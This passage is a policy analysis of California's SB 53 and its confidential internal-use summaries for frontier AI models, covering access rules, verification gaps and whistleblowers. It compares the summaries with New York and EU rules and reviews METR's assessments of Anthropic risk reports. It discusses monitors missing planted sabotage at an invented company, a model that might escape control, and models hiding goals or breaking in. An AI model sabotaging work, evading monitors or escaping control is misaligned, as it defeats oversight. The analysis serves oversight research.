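Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a way to report on them. After that, it could draw on test results and safety documents it already produces. This expectation is reasonable, but it isn't a finding, because they did not estimate the staff time or money involved. It is also more convincing for counts than for experiments. Anthropic already tracks how many agents it is running and how many of their actions it blocks, but it would have to pay for each new trial of how much a model helps people develop a biological weapon.

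Delaney and colleagues would let companies refer to recent results that remain valid instead of repeating expensive tests. A company would need to report thoroughly after a major jump in capability, but might only need to update its numbers after a quarter when little changed. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice must already describe how they use their models to develop, oversee and evaluate other models, and could reuse much of that description for California. A company should know how many people can use its unrestricted model, even if counting them takes effort.

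Trade secrets are a bigger problem for public reports than for confidential ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies give regulators details of a model's origins first and publish them after a short delay. Companies could also publish general computing figures that show how fast internal use is growing without revealing its full scale. Rivals would not see a summary sent to Cal OES unless it leaked, so the same information could go there earlier and in more detail. The forecasts in METR's example would probably be the most valuable to a competitor, and a company might reasonably want to give those to the state in person.

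A leak could also harm security, as the business groups argued when they opposed the bill. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies in other industries routinely send sensitive documents to auditors through encrypted channels. An encrypted channel protects a document on its way to the state, but not from a thief who breaks into the state's systems. Still, a summary can be useful without the details a thief would most want. Quillmere's fuller summary reveals that its monitors missed 26 acts of sabotage, but not which ones or why. A thief would learn that a weakness existed but would still have to find it. Officials who wanted the details could ask to see them at the company's offices.

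The hardest objection to answer is that reporting could discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that never tests its monitors has no embarrassing result to summarize. Charnock and colleagues reply that confidentiality reduces the damage scrutiny can do to a company's reputation, but they concede that regulators could still find its practices inadequate.

A standard list of questions would reduce this advantage. If every company had to report what share of planted sabotage its monitors caught, a company that had run no such test would have to say so and explain why. Delaney and colleagues ask for such explanations, but SB 53 currently allows companies to leave the question out.

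## Who in the California government can read the summaries?

Some Cal OES staff can read an internal-use summary, but members of the public can't obtain one from the state. SB 53 doesn't name any other readers. It lets Cal OES forward two other kinds of confidential report to the Governor, the Legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Whether most of the state government can read them therefore depends on whether the omission bars Cal OES from sharing them.

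### The need-to-know limit

Section 22757.13(b)(2) requires Cal OES to protect reports on internal use from unauthorized access and to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". Governments apply the same principle to classified documents, which even a senior official with every clearance can't read unless their current work requires it. The word "specific" makes the test stricter, so a general responsibility for emergencies or AI policy would probably not be enough.

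The California Legislature did not define a need to know, say who decides whether somebody has one, or require Cal OES to record who opens each summary. It left those details to the agency. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the act sets no penalty for an official who shows a summary to someone without a need to know. That official could still face discipline at work or liability under other laws.

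The provision refers to "personnel" without limiting the term to Cal OES staff, so it could include employees of other agencies. It also covers "any reports related to internal use", not just the summaries, so the need-to-know limit applies if a company reports a critical safety incident involving an internal model.

### Who works at Cal-CSIC?

Developers submit summaries through a portal linked from Cal-CSIC's website. Cal OES uses the same portal for reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also submit. Those reports follow different sharing rules, so someone has to separate them from the summaries. The web page does not identify who reads the filings or describe an access policy. Cal OES may have an unpublished policy, and it would have good reason not to name readers whom a spy might target. But it could safely publish the number of readers, the agencies they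 work for and the criteria for approving them.

According to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), Cal OES carries out California's homeland security strategy by overseeing Cal-CSIC and the State Threat Assessment System, a network for sharing threat intelligence. Cal-CSIC's mission is to make cyber incidents rarer and less severe, so it is well suited to the parts of a summary about hacking or stolen model weights but poorly suited to a passage on biological weapons. The state employee best able to understand that passage may work in a public health laboratory with no connection to Cal-CSIC.

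Several agencies staff the center. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), a report to lawmakers, calls Cal OES, the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol its "core four" partners. Matthew Beevers testified for the Military Department, at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, that 42 of its cyber personnel work across state government. Only some of them work at Cal-CSIC, while others support the Department of Technology and the Military Department's own network.

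Government Code section 8586.5, which established Cal-CSIC in statute, also makes representatives of the Attorney General's office, the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI members of the center. Membership alone can't amount to a specific need to know, because the limit would then exclude almost nobody at the center.

It is less clear whether a particular partner employee could qualify. Suppose the invented company Quillmere files the fuller of its two summaries, which discloses that its monitors missed 26 of 200 planted acts of sabotage. Cal OES might ask a Military Department software specialist at Cal-CSIC how worrying that is. The specialist would need the summary to answer, and SB 53 does not require readers to be employed by Cal OES. A lawyer who reads the law strictly could object that the specialist belongs to another agency, and that the Legislature dealt with sharing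 between agencies in a separate clause that does not include the summaries.

The specialist can probably read the summary, because Cal OES would be using the specialist for its own work rather than giving the document to the Military Department. On that reading, the specialist could not take the summary back to a commander or mention it to colleagues on the department's network. A Highway Patrol investigator at the next desk, working on an unrelated ransomware case, would have no right to see it.

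Cal-CSIC may find such separation difficult, because its main purpose is to share information. In its report to lawmakers, Cal OES describes automated exchanges of threat intelligence with state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as a tracker that combines data on cyber incidents from various sources. Insights from the tracker go to California's fusion centers, where agencies pool intelligence. The report's measures of success include producing and distributing more intelligence reports and working more closely with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. State law requires Cal-CSIC to coordinate with Homeland Security, according to a budget proposal published by the California Department of Finance.

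All of this makes sense for a warning about a new computer virus, which is more useful the more people receive it, but an internal-use summary should go only to people who need to know what it says. Nothing public suggests that Cal OES has put summaries into its shared systems, but the need-to-know limit would require it to keep them out, or at least to block most of those systems' users from opening them.

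### How many people has the state paid for?

Before SB 53 passed, the Assembly's floor analysis (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading*, 2025) warned that Cal OES might face significant one-time costs for extra work and for incident-reporting computer systems, plus ongoing costs that might reach the low millions of dollars a year.

The state provided much less than that. The Governor's budget requested $618,000 a year and two positions for Cal OES, and the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report 2026-2027 Budget* (2026) shows that the final agreement kept both figures. According to the committee, the money is for establishing the two reporting channels, one for incidents and one for summaries. The committee does not specify where in Cal OES the two employees would work or whether either would read the summaries.

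Lawmakers had little occasion to ask about this, because the Senate subcommittee's agenda for 5 March 2026 listed the request under "Implementation of Legislation", in a group of items that officials would not present at the hearing. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review staff noted that Cal OES's other two requests on the list roughly matched earlier cost estimates, but the SB 53 request did not. The administration said that late amendments to the bill had kept Cal OES's costs out of the earlier analysis. This seems to conflict with the Assembly's floor analysis, which did estimate those costs, although the administration may have meant a different document.

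| Agency | Positions for SB 53 in 2026-27 | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 a year | Channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads | 8 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year | Employees' complaints, an annual report and enforcement |
| Department of Technology | 1 | Funding for the position, plus $360,000 once | Recommendations on whom the law should cover |

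Cal OES, the only agency that SB 53 clearly allows to read the summaries, thus received a quarter as many new positions as the Department of Justice. For comparison, the Governor requested three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. Cal OES could also use existing staff, since the Governor's budget gave it 1,914 positions in all and Cal-CSIC has its own specialists, but those people already have other jobs.

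A staff of two is less likely to leak a summary than a staff of twenty, but two people are unlikely to understand virology, AI training and insider threats equally well. They may have to ask colleagues at partner agencies for help, and every request adds a reader. Cal OES would then have to decide how much of a summary each helper needs to see, and a biologist, for example, might need only one paragraph.

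The new funding also began with California's fiscal year on 1 July, six months after SB 53 took effect. A company that filed by calendar quarter would have sent two summaries by then, so existing staff would have had to receive them.

### The forwarding clause

Section 22757.13(e)(1) lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send certain reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It applies to reports of critical safety incidents and to reports from employees under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. It does not mention internal-use summaries.

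Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, treat this as a power to forward reports generally, but on the plain text that reading is too broad. The next paragraph seems to support them because it requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security "when transmitting reports", without repeating which reports are meant. But that paragraph only limits the power granted in the first, and it would be strange for a caution about sharing to increase the number of documents officials may share.

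It is harder to decide whether the omission forbids Cal OES from sharing summaries. Courts often infer that lawmakers who list some things mean to exclude similar things they leave out. The inference is fairly strong here because the California Legislature clearly had the summaries in mind. The next subdivision, (f), which deals with public records, covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports, and the findings in Section 6 also mention all three. A drafter who wanted Cal OES to forward the summaries could have copied that list into (e). Allowing Cal OES to send a summary to the whole Legislature would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to restrict it to people with a specific need.

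The omission may also have been an oversight. Earlier versions of the bill required companies to publish their assessments, so no official would have needed permission to forward one. When lawmakers made the assessments confidential, they may have remembered to exempt them from public records law but forgotten to let officials forward them. This is speculation, and a court would normally apply the law as written even if it contained an oversight.

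Those who favor sharing can also argue that SB 53 does not expressly prohibit it. State agencies often give one another confidential records. An agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others, but Government Code section 7921.505 makes an exception for disclosure to a government agency that agrees to keep the record confidential. Only people whom the head of the receiving agency has authorized in writing may then obtain the information.

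This provision means only that sharing a summary with another agency need not make it public. It doesn't give Cal OES permission to share one. SB 53's specific need-to-know restriction would still apply, so the argument succeeds only if the person at the other agency meets that test. Cal OES could satisfy both rules by sending a summary to a named official who needed it, after the official's agency had agreed in writing to protect it.

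The rules for incident reports give this argument some support. The need-to-know limit covers an incident report about an internal model, yet the forwarding clause expressly lets Cal OES send that report to other parts of government. The limit evidently does not always confine a document to Cal OES. Opponents could answer that the forwarding clause is an exception to the limit, so its omission of the summaries matters.

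The omission probably prevents Cal OES from routinely copying summaries to everyone on the forwarding list. It is much weaker evidence against showing one summary to an official who needs it to carry out a legal duty. The need-to-know limit seems the right test for such an official, and access should vary by office.

Those offices can get some of the same information in other ways. If a summary describes an event that is also a critical safety incident, the company must send Cal OES a separate incident report, which the agency may forward. An employee responsible for managing the risk of such incidents may also alert the Attorney General, under the act's whistleblower protections, to a specific and substantial danger to the public. The Attorney General may then forward the employee's report, even if it repeats material from the company's summary. The sharing rules are therefore stricter for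 the company's summary than for an employee's account of the same facts.

### The Attorney General

The Attorney General has the best claim to read a summary of any official outside Cal OES, because only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to transmit a compliant summary or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. State lawyers could prove that a summary never arrived from Cal OES's filing records alone, but they would have to read a summary to prove it was misleading.

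That looks like a specific need, but it probably arises only when there is something to investigate. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to send the Attorney General a copy of each summary, and a lawyer following up an employee's complaint would have a stronger claim to see the summaries than one browsing them for possible violations. Cal OES staff would also have to recognize a suspicious summary before referring it to anyone.

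The state's spending plans do not suggest that the Department of Justice expects to receive the summaries routinely. The Assembly Budget Committee (2026) listed the work of the department's eight new employees in an agenda for 13 April: reviewing whistleblower complaints, publishing a report to the Legislature and enforcing the act. The list did not mention internal-use summaries, though "enforcement" could include them.

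The department also expects to need about $250,000 for outside consultants with deep technical expertise. A consultant helping to investigate a misleading summary would need to see it, but "personnel" does not obviously include contractors. Cal OES could defend a reading that includes them, because governments often treat contractors as personnel when they work under the same confidentiality rules. Sharing a summary with a consultant would still be risky, because experts on frontier AI may have worked for the company under investigation or one of its rivals. Careful state lawyers would check for such conflicts and show the consultant only the relevant passages.

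### The Governor

Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, and the Governor appoints its director. Ordinarily, the Governor could therefore ask the director for any document the agency holds. But the forwarding clause lists the Governor as a recipient of incident reports, which might suggest that the Governor does not automatically get access to everything Cal OES receives.

That argument is weaker than it appears, because the clause also lets the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, forward reports. The Legislature would have needed to name the Governor for the Attorney General to be able to send employees' reports to that office, regardless of what the Governor could already get from Cal OES.

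The purpose of the request is therefore a better guide. If a summary suggested that a company was losing control of an internal model, the Governor would need the information to decide whether to declare an emergency or call federal officials, but an aide who wanted examples for a speech on AI would not need it. In a less clear case, such as a general trend across several companies, Cal OES could brief the Governor without handing over a summary. The limit formally restricts access to reports, but it refers to a need to know "the information", so officials could not avoid it by reading a summary aloud.

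### The Department of Technology

From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. On its web page about this task, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited comments through a public form by 1 June 2026.

The department must assess recent evidence relevant to the act's purposes, and the summaries qualify. If several companies reported that models just above the computing threshold posed little danger, the department might recommend raising it. But the summaries don't cover companies outside the law, which are at least as important when deciding whether the law's scope is too narrow. The department can also use public research, test results and outside comments. A summary might improve its recommendations, but it could make recommendations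 without one, so its need for the summaries is probably not specific enough.

This is true even though the department is one of Cal-CSIC's core partners. One of its security specialists might read a summary while helping Cal OES, but could not then pass it to colleagues working on the definitions.

### The Legislature and the State Auditor

SB 53 gives members of the Legislature no express right to read what companies send to Cal OES. Cal OES may forward incident reports to them and must send them its annual report. Legislators also don't fit easily under the term "personnel", which usually refers to an organization's staff.

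Legislators have stronger powers under other laws. Government Code section 9401 allows the leaders of each house and committee chairs to issue subpoenas, so a committee could summon the director of Cal OES and demand the summaries. SB 53 does not mention such subpoenas. The director could argue that a specific confidentiality rule overrides a general power. The committee could reply that lawmakers do not give up their power to investigate an agency by leaving that power unmentioned.

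The committee's position seems somewhat stronger, but both sides would have reason to compromise. Legislative hearings are normally public, and a committee that released a description of a company's security weaknesses could cause the harm that lawmakers wanted to prevent by making the summaries confidential. Cal OES might offer a private briefing, or copies without the most sensitive passages. A committee could also ask the company directly, which would avoid the dispute over Cal OES's duties.

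The State Auditor, who examines how state agencies spend money and do their work, has a clearer legal basis for reading the summaries. Government Code section 8545.2 gives the Auditor access to the records of any state agency. A confidentiality law blocks that access only if it has a provision specifically doing so, and SB 53 has none. Under section 5 of SB 53, the act's duties are also "cumulative" with duties under other laws and do not relieve anyone of those other duties. Cal OES therefore still appears to have a duty to open its records to the Auditor.

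An auditor would still need to be working on an audit, which might examine whether Cal OES had restricted access properly, whether each company had filed on time, or what the two new employees had done. The Auditor's staff would have to follow the same limits on releasing a summary as Cal OES employees, so they could publish their findings about the agency but not the companies' secrets. Lawmakers who wanted to know whether the system was working might find an audit more useful than a subpoena, since they could learn this without bringing any summaries into a hearing.

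### Federal agencies

SB 53 lets California forward incident reports to the federal government, but that permission doesn't cover the summaries. Federal agencies would probably be interested in the summaries too, and they employ specialists in nuclear weapons, biological threats and foreign espionage whom Cal OES is unlikely to have. But an agency could find a summary useful without having a specific need for it.

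The case for sharing is stronger when California needs federal help. If a summary contained signs that a foreign intelligence service had recruited an employee, Cal OES might reasonably conclude that an FBI counterintelligence agent needed the relevant facts. Cal-CSIC already coordinates with federal agencies as part of its work. Opponents would answer that the Legislature knew this when it left the summaries out of the forwarding clause. Cal OES could ease this problem by asking the company to contact the FBI itself, which SB 53 does not prevent.

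A state confidentiality law generally can't block a valid federal demand, such as a federal grand jury subpoena. Federal agencies also have their own ways of getting information from AI companies, so they may rarely need California's copies of the summaries.

### Courts

A judge might have to read a summary if the Attorney General sued over it. The state could ask the court to seal the summary, and the judge would weigh the need for secrecy against the public's right to see court records. The need-to-know limit binds Cal OES, not judges, so it would not determine whether the judge grants the request.

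If a developer's internal model damaged another firm's computers, that firm might sue and demand the developer's summaries from Cal OES to learn whether the developer had foreseen the danger. Cal OES would have a good chance of keeping them confidential. Under Evidence Code section 1040, a public agency can refuse to disclose information it received in confidence if another statute forbids disclosure, or if the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for the evidence.

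The firm would have a better chance of getting the summary by asking the developer. SB 53 exempts a summary from public records requests, but it does not give the developer a privilege to withhold its own copy from an opponent in court. The developer could ask the court to limit who may read it. Some developers may consider this when deciding how candid to be, since a summary that admits a weakness could later be used as evidence that the developer knew about it.

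### The public

SB 53 exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which gives people a general right to inspect state records, so a journalist, rival company or university researcher who requested them would be refused. The official digest at the start of the act mistakenly says the exemption covers risk from "internet use" rather than internal use, but the digest is not the operative law.

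The exemption covers the report itself, whichever agency holds it. If Cal OES lawfully gave a summary to the Attorney General, a journalist could not obtain it through a records request to the Attorney General. An official's memo analyzing a summary is less clearly a "report of assessments" under section 22757.13(f), but other exemptions would probably protect much of it.

The exemption from the records act would not by itself forbid Cal OES from releasing a summary voluntarily, because such exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a document but don't require it to. The need-to-know limit prevents public release because it restricts access to personnel with a specific need for the information.

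SB 53 requires three annual reports to lawmakers, but none of them has to cover the summaries. The anonymized report that Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027 covers only critical safety incidents. The Attorney General's report covers employees' complaints, and the Department of Technology's covers definitions.

The incident report could still reveal a little about internal use, because companies must state whether each incident involved internal use and Cal OES could publish how many did. Cal OES would have to leave out anything that might compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a total of one or two might identify the company. The report would not include an internal problem that falls short of a critical safety incident, even if a company had described it at length in its summary.

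### Readers at a glance

The entries marked "arguable" are inferences from SB 53 and other state laws, because SB 53 does not address those readers directly. The last column shows how much more freely Cal OES may share incident reports.

| Possible reader | Access to an internal-use summary | Main reason | May Cal OES forward an incident report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES staff who handle the summaries | Clearly allowed | Their work gives them a specific need | Not applicable |
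| Other Cal OES staff | Excluded unless they have a specific need | Working for the agency is not enough | Not applicable |
| Partner employees at Cal-CSIC | Arguable; probably allowed if Cal OES assigns them to the work | "Personnel" is not limited to Cal OES employees | Yes, to appropriate state agencies |
| Attorney General | Arguable; strong case during an investigation | Only the Attorney General can enforce the act | Yes |
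| Governor | Arguable; strong case in an emergency | Cal OES is part of the Governor's office | Yes |
| State Auditor | Arguable; strong case during an audit | State law gives the Auditor access to agency records | Yes, if an appropriate state agency |
| Legislature | Arguable; would probably need a subpoena | SB 53 gives lawmakers no express access | Yes |
| Department of Technology | Arguable; weak case | It can recommend new definitions without the summaries | Yes, if an appropriate state agency |
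| Federal agencies | Arguable; weak case without a subpoena | The forwarding clause omits the summaries | Yes |
| Courts | Arguable; depends on the case | Judges decide what evidence they need and whether to seal it | The forwarding clause does not name courts |
| Public | Excluded | Public records exemption and need-to-know limit | No; only anonymized, combined information |

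## Can the state check the summaries or act on them?

Cal OES can read an internal-use summary and ask the company about it, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do either. The act also doesn't expressly let the agency demand the assessment behind a summary or order a company to stop using a model. A company that knowingly misleads the state about a serious risk breaks the law, but officials would usually need an employee, an outside evaluator or an accident to reveal the deception.

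### Receiving, reviewing, verifying and responding

A summary can protect people only if the state receives it, reads it, checks whether it is true and responds. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final text of SB 53, covers only the first step in detail. Its rules for incident reports go somewhat further.

| Step | Incident report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
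| Receiving | Cal OES must set up a channel, and developers must use it | Cal OES must set up a confidential channel, and large developers must send summaries |
| Reviewing | Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public | No instruction |
| Verifying | No express power to demand records | No express power to demand records |
| Responding | Cal OES may forward the report and must cover reviewed incidents in an anonymized annual report | No instruction |

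Section 22757.13(d) requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports and permits it to review reports from the public, but neither provision mentions the summaries. Cal OES can still read them, because a rule limiting access to people with a need to know implies that some people will have that need. Reading them seems to be optional, though. California courts can order an agency to perform a duty that a statute clearly imposes, so a resident who suspected that Cal OES wasn't reading the summaries would have little basis for seeking such an order.

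It would also be hard to find out what Cal OES does with the summaries. Its annual report covers incidents that it "reviewed", so the public can see some of its work on incident reports but none of its work on summaries. Workload doesn't explain the difference, since ten companies filing every quarter would send 40 summaries a year. Even an office with two new positions could read that many, though perhaps not closely enough to notice what was missing.

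An official who doubts a figure in a summary can ask the company about it, but the company can decline to explain. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express right to see the full assessment, interview the staff who wrote it or test the model. The Attorney General is better placed to get records, because Government Code section 11180 et seq. lets the heads of state departments subpoena them when investigating matters within their jurisdiction. Cal OES might claim the same power, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. But the Attorney General would need a reason to investigate, and that reason might be in a document that Cal OES holds.

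The state would find it even harder to act on a summary than to check it, because SB 53 does not prohibit using a dangerous model. Suppose Quillmere, the invented company, truthfully reported that Heron 4 might well escape the company's control within months and that employees would keep using the model. Quillmere would have met its duty to report, and would violate the act only if it had promised in its own framework to restrict the model in those circumstances. Even then, SB 53 does not expressly give anyone the power to order a pause.

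To act on a summary, the state would have to rely on older laws. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a public nuisance, and the Governor can proclaim an emergency when conditions of disaster or extreme peril exist. Lawmakers wrote neither power with an unreleased AI model in mind. A judge would probably want much more evidence than a summary before ordering a company to switch off a system that had not yet harmed anyone.

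### Summaries without data

Kwon and Casper see the summaries as an improvement on incident reports, which reach the state only after something has gone wrong. They object mainly that SB 53 requires summaries but not the evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs. Officials therefore have to accept a company's description of a model that outsiders usually can't examine.

Quillmere's fuller summary, for example, states that monitors caught 174 of 200 planted acts of sabotage, or 87%. An official who has only the summary can check the percentage but nothing about the test itself. With the test records, the official could also see what kinds of sabotage the monitors missed, whether the planted acts were realistic and whether Quillmere had discarded an earlier test with a worse result.

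Other industries give regulators much more access. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear facilities with access to live monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. The comparison is fair for access, but nobody can measure whether a model is hiding its goals as reliably as a nuclear inspector can tell whether a temperature is safe. With better access, California could check whether a company had described its evidence fairly, which is easier than establishing whether the model was safe.

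Their second objection is that a quarterly summary can quickly go out of date. They imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do far more, even though the company judged each change too small to matter. It may also have split into several variants, each adapted to different work. If use of a model doubles every month, as Epoch AI's analysis suggested was roughly true of coding agents at OpenAI, that use will be eight times as large by the next quarterly filing.

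This objection is stronger against a single summary than against a series. If Quillmere ran the same tests each quarter, the change in February would show up in the March or June figures. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to repeat any test, so they could keep reporting new assessments that can't be compared with the old ones.

More frequent summaries would reduce the delay but would be no easier to verify. Kwon and Casper instead suggest that companies keep continuous logs of test results, incidents and changes to their systems for a regulator to inspect. An official could then go back and see what happened in February. The logs would be a burden to keep, and the state would need people who could interpret them. Kwon and Casper also suggest an escalation procedure that would start when a company reports a certain capability or level of risk. California has no such procedure, so an official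 who reads an alarming summary has to work out what to do next.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But according to Kwon and Casper, officials would first have to know which company to ask and what to ask for, and they might not know either if a model is used only inside the company. California's summaries could provide that information, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let the state follow up on it.

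### What stops a company from misleading the state?

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Neither prohibition is limited to public statements, so both apply to the summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty over a violation.

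The ban should deter invented test results and selective accounts that leave a false impression. If Quillmere had run its sabotage test twice, and its monitors had caught 90 acts the first time and 174 the second, reporting only the second result could be misleading unless it had fixed the monitors in between. The ban does much less to deter vagueness, because a statement like "we assessed loss of control and judged the risk acceptable" contains almost nothing that could be false.

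The act excuses a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The second condition matters because a company can sincerely believe something without good reason. If it told the state that no model had ever left its test environment, a court could ask how carefully the company had looked. The exception would probably protect a company that searched carefully and was still wrong.

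Employees are most likely to know that a summary is misleading. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

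Cal OES is not on that list, so the law steers an employee who knows the facts toward the Attorney General, while the summary goes to Cal OES. The employee may never have seen the summary, and the Attorney General doesn't automatically receive it, so someone has to bring the employee's information and the summary together.

Other staff have some protection too. SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore tell Cal OES that a summary was false. That law might not help an engineer who thought the summary was accurate but the model was dangerous, because using a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal.

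The act also makes retaliation harder to defend in court. An employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to whoever raised one. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. This quarterly sharing could strengthen the ban on misleading statements. If Quillmere's directors read in February that its monitors were failing, Quillmere would struggle to argue that it acted in good faith when it told the state the opposite in March.

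Kwon and Casper consider whistleblowers essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. But an insider has to recognize the problem, understand why a regulator would care and risk their career. If a few people wrote a misleading summary together, they might all have reasons to keep quiet. If the company believes something untrue, its employees may too.

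### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk report

No outsider has published a review of an internal-use summary, but METR has reviewed a similar document from Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. An official at Cal OES would also have to judge a company by its own written account, but a much shorter one.

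Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A company can lose the reassurance of limited capability as soon as it trains a stronger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that hidden severe misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. An official who read these claims could accept some and doubt others, but could not do so with a summary that said only "we judge the risk to be low".

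Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Readers with the right expertise can find such weaknesses in an argument without seeing raw data, but they can't find evidence that the company overlooked or left out.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public worried METR because they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for having a confidential channel, because a company told a trusted reader something important that it would not publish. But METR learned this from specific examples, which SB 53 doesn't require companies to include in their summaries.

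METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic provided the private report and extensive other non-public data. With this access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

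*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which also gave different impressions of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was not yet a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

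The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and a court would be unlikely to find it materially misleading under SB 53. But a reader could easily have concluded that a doubling was some way off. A company could leave out the same uncertainty when it condenses an assessment for Cal OES, without anyone intending to deceive, and only someone with both the full assessment and the summary would notice.

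A reader who can ask questions may also get a better document. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report. In the first, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In the second, METR took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Cal OES could likewise criticize a company's summary and ask for a better one, though the company would be free to refuse.

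Gathering raw records for an outsider can expose mistakes before the outsider sees the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company initially missed one of its models' four break-ins. Its first search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It could have written a summary of the first search without going back to the records.

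In its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. If specialists with full access can't settle such a question, Cal OES should not expect to do so from a summary.

### New York, Europe and evaluators inside the companies

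The closest equivalent to California's duty is a nearly identical one in New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. As Kwon and Casper described it in January 2026, large developers must send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office has no independent way to verify the summaries.

New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. This lets the office notice when a registered company fails to file. Registration wouldn't reveal which internal models a company has, though, and a developer that operates entirely outside New York may not have to register. California has no register. It can partly rely on published frameworks instead, because every large developer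 must have one, but a company that ignored SB 53 entirely would publish no framework and send no summary.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it has no whistleblower provisions of its own. Neither state is clearly better at finding a false summary, though New York is more likely to notice that one is missing and California is more likely to hear from an employee who knows that one is wrong.

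In the European Union, regulators can receive much more detail about some models. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a "model report" with evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities. They must update it when those capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains access to more tools. As in California, the company is the first to judge whether a change is big enough.

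Kwon and Casper note that a company must submit this report when it places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, they expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. The EU's system would then be better than California's for released models but worse for models that never leave the company, because California's summary must at least concern an actual assessment.

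The position may be better than that, because the law is unsettled. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use. It can also apply to companies outside the EU if their systems' output is used there. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and research done before a system enters service.

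Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, adds that a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If that includes a company's own research tools, the company might owe a detailed model report on an internal model. Kwon and Casper rely on the recital to argue that the act covers most internal models, but this argument is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that regulators will not see detailed reports on them.

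For a model that the AI Act does cover, Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission request documents from the developer and evaluate the model. Cal OES can't do either.

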